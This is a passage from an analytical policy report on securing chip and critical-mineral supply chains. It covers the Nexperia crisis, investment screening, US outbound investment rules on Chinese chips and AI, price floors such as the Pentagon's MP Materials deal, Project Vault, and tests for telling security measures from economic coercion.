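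Blocking the original sale might not have prevented the crisis. The Dongguan plant already existed when NXP owned the business, and China could have blocked its exports under a Dutch owner too, because the plant is in China. Chinese ownership did, however, bring on the American restrictions and the Dutch order, and it gave the local managers a parent company to side with against headquarters. To protect supply, a screening official in 2017 would have done better to examine where Nexperia packaged its chips than who was buying the company.

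### Why simple chips can stop a car factory

Buyers could not quickly replace Nexperia's products, even though companies such as Infineon and Onsemi make similar parts and none of the technology is new. Carmakers test and approve each component for safety, which can take months, and they kept only small stocks of parts that had always been easy to get.

If a car contains 500 of these parts at two cents each, the manufacturer spends $10 on them, and a single missing type can hold up a $40,000 car. In the model of economic threats described earlier, the parts account for a tiny share of spending but are almost impossible to replace for the first few weeks. China's block was in force for about a month, which was long enough to hold up production. Substitution becomes easier with time. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers, and its customers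 have had a year to approve other suppliers. Simple chips are therefore a chokepoint for months, rather than for years as EUV machines are.

### Do ownership limits secure supply?

The case for ownership limits rests on four premises:

1. An owner can decide what a company makes, who gets it and who sees the technology.
2. A rival government can make investors from its country use that power on its behalf.
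3. The host government could not stop them in time with its other laws.
4. If it turns the foreign buyer away, somebody else will fund and run the company.

Owners have power over a company, and an offtake agreement can extend that power to investors with very few shares. It is much harder to establish whether a rival government would use it. The HieFo order only predicts that the company "might take action" that harms national security, and the public documents describe no chips that HieFo diverted. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but outsiders can almost never check such predictions. In the Nexperia case, the Chinese government used its own export law and did not need Wingtech's shares.

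Whether laws other than investment screening would be enough depends on what the company owns. A mine stays in the country, so if a foreign owner sent all its lithium abroad during a shortage, the government could require export licences or take over the mine. An owner who left the deposit undeveloped would be harder to deal with, because ordering the owner to mine would not fund the work. A foreign owner of a chip designer could transfer its know-how abroad in an afternoon, and no later law could bring it back. The argument for screening is therefore stronger for chip designers than for mining companies.

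### The capital that mines need

Blocking a foreign buyer makes supply more secure only if the company can survive and grow without that buyer, and mining companies object to screening on these grounds. Small explorers have no income, and Chinese companies are among the few investors willing to wait a decade for a mine. If an explorer needs $50 million and the best remaining investor offers 30% less per share than the Chinese one, the explorer has to issue 43% more shares to raise the same sum (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). If nobody else makes an offer, the mine won't be built, and blocking the Chinese investor won't have secured any supply.

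Solaris Resources, a Canadian company with a large copper project in Ecuador, agreed in January 2024 to sell 15% of its shares to Zijin for C$130 million. The companies dropped the deal in May because they did not expect Canadian approval in time. Solaris then moved its headquarters out of Canada, and a year later it raised $200 million from Royal Gold, an American company. Screening deterred Zijin's investment, as the objection predicts, and Canada gained no copper, but Solaris found other funding for the project.

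Wider evidence suggests that screening deters some foreign investment, but does not show how much supply is lost as a result. The economists Vera Eichenauer and Feicheng Wang, in *Mild Deglobalization* (2024), found fewer foreign acquisitions in sectors where governments had tightened screening. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018 as CFIUS grew stricter, but China was also limiting its companies' spending abroad. Chinese investors still filed 33 CFIUS notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country. Counts of filings omit deals that companies never attempted, and acquisition figures do not separate harmless takeovers from dangerous ones, or new mines from changes of owner.

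Governments can reduce the burden of screening by speeding it up for investors they trust. The US Treasury proposed a Known Investor Program to do this in 2026. The program should help a Japanese trading house that wants to buy a stake in an American refinery, but a mineral exploration company whose only offer comes from China would still need an allied investor or a government to provide the money instead.

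## Limits on investing in a rival's chip industry

Most governments that screen foreign buyers leave their own investors free to put money into companies abroad. Outbound investment rules limit these investments or require investors to report them. The United States has had such rules since 2 January 2025, covering Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. China's controls instead mainly stop its own technology companies from leaving.

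### What an export licence does not cover

If an American venture capital firm invests $20 million in a Shanghai chip designer, no controlled item crosses a border, so export controls do not apply. The designer often also gets what the Treasury Department, which runs the US programme, calls "intangible benefits", such as a better reputation, help with management, contacts for hiring, access to markets and easier fundraising later. A partner at the firm might tell the founders which engineers to hire and which customers to approach first, and very little of that advice counts as controlled technology.

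### Who and what the US rule covers

The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. They must also take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making banned investments. The rule covers investments in companies from China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on the listed technologies. A company based elsewhere also counts if Chinese citizens or firms own at least half of it.

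The rule covers share purchases, joint ventures, new plants, and loans that give the lender a share of the profits or a seat on the board. It does not cover ordinary bank loans. Some deals are illegal, while others need no permission but must be reported within 30 days of closing.

| What the Chinese company does | Illegal to invest | Investor must report |
|---|---|---|
| Designs chips | Chips in the upper category of the US export rules | All other chips |
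| Makes logic chips | 16/14 nanometres or smaller | Most older types |
| Makes memory chips | DRAM at 18 nanometres or smaller; flash with 128 or more layers | Older types |
| Makes gallium-compound chips | All | None |
| Packages chips | Advanced packaging | Ordinary packaging |
| Develops design software or machines for making wafers in volume | All | None |
| Develops AI | Intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Trained with more than 10²³ operations, or intended for certain uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots |

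A deal that an investor would otherwise only have to report becomes illegal if the Chinese company is on the Entity List or one of several similar lists.

The AI thresholds let through some important developers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion parameters for each one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

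That is 33 times the reporting threshold but a third of the threshold for a ban. Based on computing power alone, an American could have bought a stake in one of China's leading AI developers in early 2025 and would only have had to report it.

### A venture fund and a pension fund

Suppose a Californian venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 10% of a private Shanghai company. The company's AI chip performs 320 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulate operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 5,120 (2 × 320 × 8). The upper category starts at 4,800, so the investment is illegal. If the chip scored as low as Nvidia's H20, the fund could invest and report the deal afterwards.

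The fund must find out which chip the company designs, because the rule holds investors responsible for what they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". Investing through a Cayman Islands fund would not avoid the rule. The rule treats a fund's investment adviser as its parent, so the Californian managers would still have to try to stop the deal.

Now suppose the chip designer lists its shares in Shanghai. An American pension fund with $100 billion keeps 2% of its money in a US-registered index fund, which invests 0.5% of its assets in the designer. The pension fund's stake is worth $10 million, half as much as the venture deal, but it is legal and nobody has to report it. The rule exempts shares traded on any exchange, as well as registered index and mutual funds, as long as the investor gets no more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder.

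The exemption makes sense for most purchases, because the money goes to another shareholder and an index fund gives the company no advice. It is harder to defend when a listed company sells new shares, because the company gets the money. The rule would still apply if the pension fund put $50 million into a Hong Kong venture fund that it knew was likely to back Chinese chip companies, and the venture fund then bought part of the designer, unless a contract kept the pension fund's money out of such deals. Since 2021, a separate order has forbidden Americans to buy shares in certain Chinese companies with alleged military ties, including SMIC.

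### The 2025 law and the proposed rules

The US outbound investment programme began with a 2023 executive order, which a later president could have revoked. Congress put it into statute on 18 December 2025, when it passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the annual defence law. The act, whose definitions are reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589*, extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies it covers. It lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to the Military.com article *COINS Act* (2026).

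The 2025 rules remain in force until the Treasury replaces them, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026, took comments until 7 December, and must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027.

Treasury's proposal would ban investment in any company from these countries that develops AI, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). It would remove the computing thresholds and the option of reporting a deal instead. Under the interpretation in Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the definition of AI includes robots, self-driving vehicles and drones that run on a model. American venture funds might therefore be barred from investing in a Chinese maker of robot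 lawnmowers.

For chips, the US Treasury's proposed rule would add bans on investment in high-bandwidth memory, inputs for deep-ultraviolet lithography and optical parts for data centres. It would also ban much investment in biotechnology, which Congress had not listed. A reportable deal would become illegal if the target, or one of its affiliates, is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. An American firm could no longer start a joint venture with an Alibaba subsidiary to design chips, even simple ones. It could still buy Alibaba's listed shares, because the proposal excludes stock purchases and investments of $50,000 or less (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

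### Conditions on chip subsidies

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars companies that accept its subsidies from substantially expanding chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. A company that breaks this rule may have to repay its whole award.

The Commerce Department set these limits in 2023. Over ten years, a recipient may not add production lines or floor space that raise an advanced plant's capacity by more than 5%, so a plant that makes 100,000 wafers a month could add only 5,000. The limit is about 10% at existing plants for older chips (28 nanometres or above for logic chips). A recipient can exceed that, or build a new plant for older chips, if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in the same country. Another condition restricts joint research and technology licensing with Chinese companies.

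Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC all accepted awards, so these conditions apply to their plants in China. The conditions do not cover new machines that improve the chips made on an existing production line without adding capacity, but the licences for American machines do.

### Europe, Britain and Japan

In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that EU members review their companies' investments in chips, AI and quantum technology outside the EU, going back to the start of 2021. It asked for full reports by the end of June 2026. The recommendation is not binding and does not ask governments to stop any deal. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have proposed binding limits.

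European companies often invest in China through joint ventures, which makes limits more costly for them. In 2022, for example, Volkswagen announced it would spend about €2.4 billion on a partnership with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese designer of chips for self-driving cars. Today, an American carmaker would at least have to report such a deal, and the Treasury's proposal would probably ban it.

Britain has no general outbound programme either, but its investment screening law covers sales of technology as well as companies. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Beijing company. Japan relies mainly on technology controls. Since the end of 2024, companies have had to tell the government before transferring certain manufacturing know-how abroad, such as how to make the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography.

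The American rule gives allies a small incentive to go further, because the Treasury can exempt deals involving countries that address similar risks themselves. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners as well, because American companies complain that European competitors can still make investments that they cannot.

### China's hold on companies that leave

China requires licences for exports of listed technologies, which since 2020 have included the recommendation algorithms that apps such as TikTok use. The government also pressures founders. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

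The best-documented case is Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In spring 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture firm, and the Treasury looked into whether the investment broke the new rules. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

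Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began an investigation soon afterwards (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). In spring 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some of the data that users had created since the sale.

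Meta, an American company, gave up Manus, a Singaporean one, on China's orders. Meta has not said why it complied, but it earns about a tenth of its revenue from advertisers in China, and Manus's founders are Chinese citizens.

The American rule exempts a purchase if it buys out every Chinese owner and the company no longer counts as Chinese. The exemption exists because the technology ends up under American ownership, which also gives Beijing a reason to block the sale. Chinese founders who stay in China can therefore lose access to American investors, and those who leave can still be prevented from selling to American buyers.

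The Treasury's proposal would make moving abroad less useful to Chinese companies. A company would count as Chinese if Chinese citizens or firms could direct its management, even if they owned less than half its shares. Rhodium thinks the Treasury wants to avoid another case like Manus, whose move to Singapore made it hard to justify reviewing Benchmark's investment.

### How much did American investment matter?

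American venture investment in China fell about 70% well before the rules took effect, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data firm PitchBook. President Biden signed his order the following year. China's crackdown on its internet companies and its Covid lockdowns probably explain more of the drop than American policy does, although some investors may have expected restrictions.

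The Treasury had estimated that the rule might affect up to 318 deals a year. It received about 100 reports in the first 21 months, or about 57 a year, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The low number is consistent with American investors continuing to pull back, but it could also mean that the ban stopped many deals or that some investors did not report theirs.

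In chips, Chinese money has largely replaced American investment. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than American venture firms had put into all Chinese start-ups in 2021. In December 2025 Moore Threads, a designer of AI chips, raised 8 billion yuan by listing in Shanghai. Investors from other countries have also put in money. In 2024 a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company bought a stake in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. The Treasury acknowledged that foreign investors might replace American ones.

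Americans were not the main investors in Chinese AI companies, even before they pulled back. *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (Weinstein and Luong, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that Americans took part in 17% of investment deals in these companies from 2015 to 2021. Those deals raised 37% of the total invested in them, but the data do not show how much of that came from Americans.

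The case for the rules therefore depends mostly on investors' know-how, which is harder to measure. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) studied the effect of new airline routes that made it quicker for American venture investors to visit companies they already owned part of. The companies then produced about 3% more patents, and other inventors cited those patents about 6% more often. Because the investors had chosen the companies before the routes opened, the result is good evidence that their involvement helps. But it measures only the effect of easier visits, so an investor's full contribution could be much larger, and it may be different in China.

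Lip-Bu Tan, whose American firm Walden International was an early investor in the chipmaker SMIC, sat on SMIC's board until 2018. His advice and contacts were probably valuable, but SMIC also had experienced managers from Taiwan and plenty of state money, so nobody can say how much slower it would have grown without him.

Much of this know-how is already in China. In 2023 the American venture firm Sequoia announced that it would separate from its Chinese arm, which now operates as HongShan. HongShan's partners kept their experience and contacts, which American rules cannot take back. A ban is more likely to hurt a young company without state backing that needs introductions to foreign customers than an established chipmaker.

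The direct cost of the current rules is low. The Treasury put it at between $4.2 million and $9.2 million a year for all investors together, not counting profits they miss. The proposed ban on AI investment would leave the Treasury knowing less about Chinese AI companies, because American investors would file far fewer of the reports it now learns from.

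## Paying for separate supply: price floors, stockpiles and subsidies

Export controls, screening and investment limits can keep a rival out of part of a supply chain, but they do not get new refineries built. A supply cutoff does not reliably lead to new ones either, because lenders have to guess what a refinery's metal will sell for once the cutoff ends.

Suppose a company borrows $400 million at 8% to build a plant that refines 4,000 tonnes a year of neodymium-praseodymium oxide (NdPr), the main rare-earth ingredient of strong magnets. Repaying the loan over ten years costs about $60 million a year, or $15 a kilogram. If running the plant costs $50 a kilogram, the company needs a price of $65. At $51 it still covers its running costs, but it has only $4 million a year left towards the $60 million it owes, so it goes bankrupt even though its plant works and it has customers.

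The $51 is the average price that MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, received in 2024, according to Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025) in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*. Falling prices had already bankrupted the mine's earlier owner, Molycorp. They also led Jervois to suspend work at its cobalt mine in Idaho, despite a Pentagon grant.

Some Western officials believe China lowers prices to ruin competitors. Resources for the Future's *Critical Mineral Policies for Supply Chain Diversification and Price Hedging* does not rule this out, but points to China's general habit of building too much capacity. A lender to those competitors loses money either way, but the cause matters more to a government offering support, because a price war may end when China gives up, while overcapacity can last for decades.

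### Five kinds of support

| Instrument | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Price floor | Guarantees a minimum price, through government payments or a tariff on cheaper imports | Whether anyone buys |
| Price-gap contract | Pays the producer the difference between the market price and an agreed price | Whether anyone buys |
| Offtake agreement | Commits a buyer to take future output | The price, unless the contract fixes it |
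| Stockpile | Stores material for use in a shortage | What the producer does once the stockpile is full |
| State shareholding | Gives the company capital in return for part of its value | The price of its product |

A price-gap contract is one way to provide a price floor. In the two-way version, called a contract for differences, the producer also pays the government when the market price rises above the agreed price.

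Offtake agreements protect producers less than they seem to. Many tie the price to the market, so a mine can sell all its output at a loss.

### Who pays for a floor

Suppose a country's manufacturers use 10,000 tonnes of NdPr a year. A domestic refinery makes 4,000 tonnes and the rest is imported. The world price is $70 a kilogram, and the government wants the refinery to receive $110.

With a price-gap contract, everyone buys at $70 and the government pays the refinery another $40 a kilogram. With a tariff, the government charges $40 on each imported kilogram, so imports cost $110 and the domestic refinery can charge the same. The tariff has to rise when the world price falls and disappear when the world price reaches $110.

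| Each year, if demand does not change | Price-gap contract | Floor enforced by tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers pay | $700 million | $1,100 million |
| Domestic refinery receives | $440 million | $440 million |
| Foreign suppliers receive | $420 million | $420 million |
| Government | Pays $160 million | Collects $240 million |

The refinery is equally well off in both cases. Taxpayers pay for the contract, while manufacturers and their customers pay for the tariff. Resources for the Future sees some merit in the tariff, because the companies that want secure supply pay for it. But those companies then compete with foreign ones that still buy at $70, and some may move abroad.

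The exporting country can also take the tariff revenue. If China idled some refineries and the world price rose to $110, the tariff would fall to zero and the $240 million would go to the foreign suppliers. A price-gap contract would cost the government nothing at that price, though manufacturers would pay as much as under the tariff.

### The Pentagon's agreement with MP Materials

In July 2025 the Pentagon combined most of these instruments in a single deal. According to MP Materials (2025), it agreed to:

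- guarantee $110 a kilogram for ten years on the NdPr that the company sells or stockpiles
- buy $400 million of preferred shares, with a warrant to buy more, which together equalled 15% of the company
- ensure that customers buy every magnet from a new factory, called 10X, for ten years after its construction
- lend $150 million for the separation of heavy rare earths

Under the price floor, the Pentagon pays MP the gap between the market price and the floor when the market price is lower. At the 2024 price, it would pay $59 a kilogram, or about $236 million a year on 4,000 tonnes, roughly MP's current annual output. At a market price of $100 a kilogram, the simple gap would be $10 a kilogram and the yearly cost would be $40 million.

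In return, Kannan and colleagues report, the Pentagon receives the first $30 million of the company's annual operating profit above $140 million, and half of anything above $170 million. A profit of $200 million would therefore bring it $45 million. The Pentagon has also gained on its shares. At the conversion price of $30.03, its $400 million buys 13.3 million ordinary shares, which were worth about $840 million two weeks after the announcement. However, much of that gain came from the Pentagon's own guarantee and would shrink if investors stopped believing in it.

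Payments began in October 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, MP received $42.3 million under the guarantee, compared with $90.6 million of ordinary revenue, according to MP Materials (2026). Its adjusted operating profit was $36.6 million, so without the payments it would have made a loss.

By the third quarter, the market price covered most of the price floor. *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that MP produced 1,018 tonnes of NdPr, 41% more than a year earlier, and sold it for around $100 a kilogram. For the fourth quarter, the company expects about $8 a kilogram from the Pentagon, or $8 million on 1,000 tonnes. This is slightly less than the gap between the floor and the market price because of MP's product mix. *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (Lazenby, 2026) notes that analysts had not expected the third-quarter profit.

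MP has been slower to produce magnets. The company planned to start shipping them to General Motors in the last quarter of 2026, with Apple to follow in 2027. It expects only modest magnet sales for several quarters, and the 10X factory should not start up until late 2028. The best evidence for the deal so far is therefore financial. A price floor is supposed to attract investment, and banks promised $1 billion for the factory on the day of the announcement. Apple invested $500 million within a week.

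Heavy rare earths remain a problem because the ore at Mountain Pass contains so little of them. Kannan and colleagues calculate that the mine could yield less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium a year even after expansion, while making 10,000 tonnes of high-performance magnets may require 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths. MP planned to begin separating dysprosium and terbium commercially in late 2026, but will have to get much of its raw material from other mines and recycling.

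The floor also looks generous. In 2025 MP's production cost was an estimated $50 to $60 a kilogram, and the company was aiming for $40. Part of the gap between the floor and MP's costs has to repay the cost of new plants, but Resources for the Future warns that governments tend to set floors too high because companies know their own costs better than governments do. A guarantee for one company can also discourage competitors that don't have one, because MP can accept a low price from a customer and collect the difference from the Pentagon. The contract requires MP to make reasonable efforts to get the best price, which limits this advantage but probably does not remove it.

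Many other American mining projects are still years from production despite billions of dollars in federal investment, according to *Trump's minerals push has yet to loosen China's grip* (Smith, 2026).

### Japan's long loan to Lynas

Japan began supporting a second supplier fourteen years before the Pentagon's deal. In 2011 a state agency, now called JOGMEC, and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, mostly as a loan. Lynas promised to supply Japanese customers with about 8,500 tonnes of rare earths a year for ten years.

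When rare-earth prices then collapsed, Lynas could not repay its loans on schedule, so its Japanese lenders postponed the payments and cut the interest rate. They agreed because they wanted the rare earths as much as the money. Molycorp, which had ordinary creditors, went bankrupt in the same slump. In 2023 JOGMEC and Sojitz invested another A$200 million to help Lynas produce heavy rare earths, and received a claim on up to 65% of its dysprosium and terbium, a share that has since risen.

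For most of this period Japan did not guarantee Lynas a price. Japan's original $250 million was mostly a loan that Lynas had to repay, and the full amount is close to what one year of MP's guarantee would cost at 2024 prices. This suggests that patient lending costs less than a price guarantee, but the evidence is a single company that survived. Lynas also had an unusually rich deposit, and a lender that lets a high-cost mine postpone repayment may lose more money later.

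### Project Vault

Most American manufacturers keep little or no stock of critical minerals. Project Vault, launched in February 2026, is meant to store minerals for them. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a US government lender, approved a loan of up to $10 billion for the project, more than twice the size of its previous largest loan. EXIM's *Week in Review* puts private investment at nearly $2 billion, while GTR's *Critical mineral stockpile project wins ‘largest ever’ US Exim loan* reports $1.67 billion from institutional investors.

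An independent company, VaultCo, runs the reserve. Manufacturers choose which minerals it buys for them and agree in advance on the price they will pay when they withdraw them. Until then, they pay a fee, storage costs and interest. Resources for the Future compares this to a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy something later at a fixed price.

Suppose a motor maker reserves 100 tonnes of NdPr at $100 a kilogram. At 5% interest, the $10 million of material costs $500,000 a year to finance, plus storage and fees. If a cutoff pushes the price to $250, the company saves $15 million and its factory keeps running. If the price drops to $60, an option holder would buy on the market instead, but a Vault customer may not be able to, because manufacturers are to withdraw set amounts each year (Fortnam 2026, *Project Vault Sends Positive Signals To Stakeholders But They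 Want More Details*).

Vault moved slowly at first. *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) reports that in September the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion to buy and store minerals for it. In mid-October VaultCo's chairman, Brett Lambert, said it was talking to more than 70 companies and would probably soon announce loans of hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly $1 billion, for a first group of a dozen or more manufacturers. He did not plan to name the borrowers, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026).

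Defence companies fear that Vault will compete with them for scarce materials and raise prices, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). The fear is reasonable for the smallest markets. At the Chinese price of mid-2023, the world's 2022 gallium output would have cost only about $150 million, so a small part of a $12 billion fund could buy most of a year's supply. Buying slowly would reduce the problem, but the reserve would be half empty if a cutoff came soon.

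Vault can be useful without new refineries. Resources for the Future recommends filling it from the cheapest source, including China, because the metal protects its owner wherever it came from. It also argues that taxpayers should not subsidise the reserve, since manufacturers unwilling to cover its costs evidently do not value the protection enough. That argument is weaker when a shortage would also harm people who are not Vault's customers, such as workers at a car factory that depends on magnets made by another company.

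### The proposed minerals bloc

The United States wants its partners to share the cost of price floors. In February 2026, Vice President JD Vance invited 54 countries and the European Union to join a trading zone with a reference price for each mineral at each stage of production. Members would enforce these prices as floors through adjustable tariffs on cheaper imports, according to *White House entices allies with critical minerals plan* (Northey and Bikales, 2026). Samantha Carl-Yoder, an industry adviser quoted in the article, doubts that the United States could finance floors alone for long.

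In the earlier example, suppose 2,000 of the 6,000 imported tonnes come from a refinery in a partner country. That refinery pays no tariff inside the bloc, so it can also sell at $110 and earns an extra $80 million a year. The importing government's tariff revenue falls from $240 million to $160 million. Manufacturers in one member country would then help pay for refineries in another.

Members would also need to agree on the reference price. Many critical minerals are not traded on an open exchange, and private deals usually follow Chinese prices. The Trump administration wants to use OPEN (Open Price Exploration for National Security), an AI model developed by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OPEN estimates what a metal should cost given labour, processing and other expenses, without the effect of alleged Chinese manipulation.

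Such an estimate still involves a political choice, because costs differ between countries. If a refinery needs a price of $110 a kilogram in California and $75 in Malaysia, a reference price of $75 leaves California without a refinery, while $110 gives the Malaysian owner a large profit at customers' expense.

### What the G7 disagreed about

In June 2026, just before the Evian summit, Reuters reported that other G7 members had resisted the plan in private talks with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry* (Payne and Scheyder, 2026) describes three main concerns.

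European officials asked who would pay the higher prices and how far down the supply chain the support should reach. A kilogram of magnet requires up to 0.4 kilograms of NdPr oxide, so a floor $40 per kilogram above the world price adds as much as $16 to the magnet's cost. Magnet makers inside the bloc would struggle to compete with Chinese ones unless the tariff also covered magnets. But that would raise costs for motor makers, who would then have the same complaint, followed by the makers of cars and robots.

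The remaining concern was who would set the reference price. In a market of 10,000 tonnes, raising it by $10 a kilogram can cost manufacturers $100 million a year, and Europeans did not want a model built in Washington to decide that. Nicola Beer of the European Investment Bank preferred an index based on real transactions in Europe, and an EU-funded agency is working on one with the trading platform Metalshub. Real transactions are easier to check than a model's estimates, but there may be few of them, and sellers may still copy the Chinese price.

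The allies also disagreed about procedure. France and Canada wanted the G7 to lead the bloc, and France proposed a permanent secretariat at the IEA or the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The United States preferred quick bilateral deals that it could expand later. Greer replied that Washington would phase in price supports to protect production of minerals and products made from them, and that other countries were "welcome" to join. More than 230 submissions to Greer's office showed that American industry was divided too.

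US officials planned to offer Japan and the EU binding agreements by the end of June, covering perhaps five to ten minerals, such as heavy rare earths, antimony, graphite and tungsten. In late July, Rooper still listed only non-binding action plans with both. The plan with Japan commits the two governments to explore price floors enforced at the border, and the plans also mention subsidies to cover price gaps. Neither Japan nor the EU appears to have signed a binding deal by early December. Washington has continued to make looser agreements, most recently with Qatar, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *US deepens Gulf partnerships with Qatar critical minerals framework*.

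### Subsidies for chip factories

Governments mostly support advanced chip factories with construction subsidies rather than price floors. An advanced factory can cost $20 billion or more to build, but it has few competitors and can usually charge enough to cover its running costs. Factories for older chips are more like refineries, because Chinese overcapacity can push down the price of their products for years.

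The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing, including grants of up to $6.6 billion for TSMC and $7.9 billion for Intel. A separate tax credit, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025, is worth as much as $7 billion on a $20 billion investment. It applies only to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026.

In August 2025 the Trump administration took a 9.9% stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion that the government had already promised the company but not yet paid. The deal removed some conditions but gave Intel no additional public money. It also did not directly address the main weakness of Intel's foundry business, its shortage of outside customers. The Pentagon's package for MP was better designed in this respect because it promised a buyer for the magnets.

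Japan promised TSMC up to ¥1.2 trillion (about $8 billion) for two factories in Kumamoto. Sony and the car-parts maker Denso own part of the business there and also need its chips, which reduces the risk that the factories will sit idle. Subsidising Rapidus, a new Japanese company, is riskier. By the end of 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to help Rapidus mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027, in competition with TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

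### Tariffs that fall on partners

Subsidies make domestic production cheaper, while tariffs make imports more expensive, including those from countries that a government calls trusted. The US tariff of January 2026 on certain advanced chips was narrow and exempted most chips for American use, but the administration said broader tariffs might follow. Taiwan negotiated a partial exemption in advance. A Taiwanese company building an American factory for 20,000 wafers a month may import the equivalent of 50,000 without paying such tariffs during construction, and 30,000 afterwards. The exemption rewards companies for moving production to the United States rather than for supplying reliably from Taiwan.

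In January, the administration decided to negotiate over processed critical minerals before imposing new tariffs on them. Atlantic Council's *US critical minerals policy goes collaborative with FORGE* (2026) describes that choice as holding "at least for now". But in 2025 the administration had put 50% tariffs on aluminium and on semi-finished copper products. Both metals are on the US critical minerals list, and Canada, a G7 member, is the largest foreign supplier of aluminium to the United States. A Canadian smelter that loses American orders has less money to invest in the secure supply both governments say they want.

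### Europe's targets

The EU set a target of making 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded that the EU was very unlikely to meet it. The European Commission itself forecast a rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030. The auditors found that the Commission controlled just 5% of the €86 billion expected under the EU's chips law, with the rest due from member states and companies. The largest chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion over about three years. Three months later, Intel cancelled a factory in Magdeburg for which Germany had promised about €10 billion.

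The auditors were just as doubtful about minerals in early 2026. They found that the EU's 2030 targets for mining, processing and recycling were not binding, that nobody had clearly justified the percentages, and that many priority projects would struggle to deliver in time. The EU had signed partnerships with 14 producer countries, yet between 2020 and 2024 its imports from them fell for about half of the materials the auditors examined.

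A lack of money seems to be a large part of the problem. Stéphane Dion, a former Canadian foreign minister, complained in October that leaders talk about critical minerals at every summit and "then the money does not come" (Forward, 2026, *EU-Canada rhetoric on critical minerals exceeds firm commitments*).

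## Telling a security measure from economic coercion

Governments that pay for separate supply chains often say they need protection from economic coercion. China says American chip controls are coercive too, and describes its own mineral licences as security measures. Scholars have been wary of ruling on these competing claims. Toohey and Wagner (2025), in *Global weaponised trade and economic coercion case studies database*, collect allegations of coercion from 2008 to 2024 without judging whether any measure was legal or legitimate.

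The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) says that a country commits economic coercion if it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and so interferes in its "legitimate sovereign choices". The targeted act can be as minor as a stated opinion.

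Under this definition, whether a measure is coercive depends on its purpose. A government that withholds a good to keep a rival weak, and asks for nothing in return, may do great harm without coercing the rival. A measure can also serve both security and coercion, as when officials restrict a good they think is dangerous and later find the restriction useful in a negotiation.

### Five tests

A measure's stated aim is the easiest evidence to check but the least informative, because any government can claim a security purpose. It is useful mainly when officials also cite a political grievance, which suggests coercion. A link to military use is better evidence of a security purpose, but chips and rare earths almost always have one, so it also matters whether the control treats arms makers differently from civilian buyers such as carmakers.

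A more revealing test is whether a government offers to ease a restriction in return for an unrelated concession, which would suggest coercion. A promise to buy soybeans does not make a dangerous chip safer to export, whereas a promise to let inspectors see who uses it might. The test is not decisive, since a government can sensibly accept a small security risk for a large benefit elsewhere.

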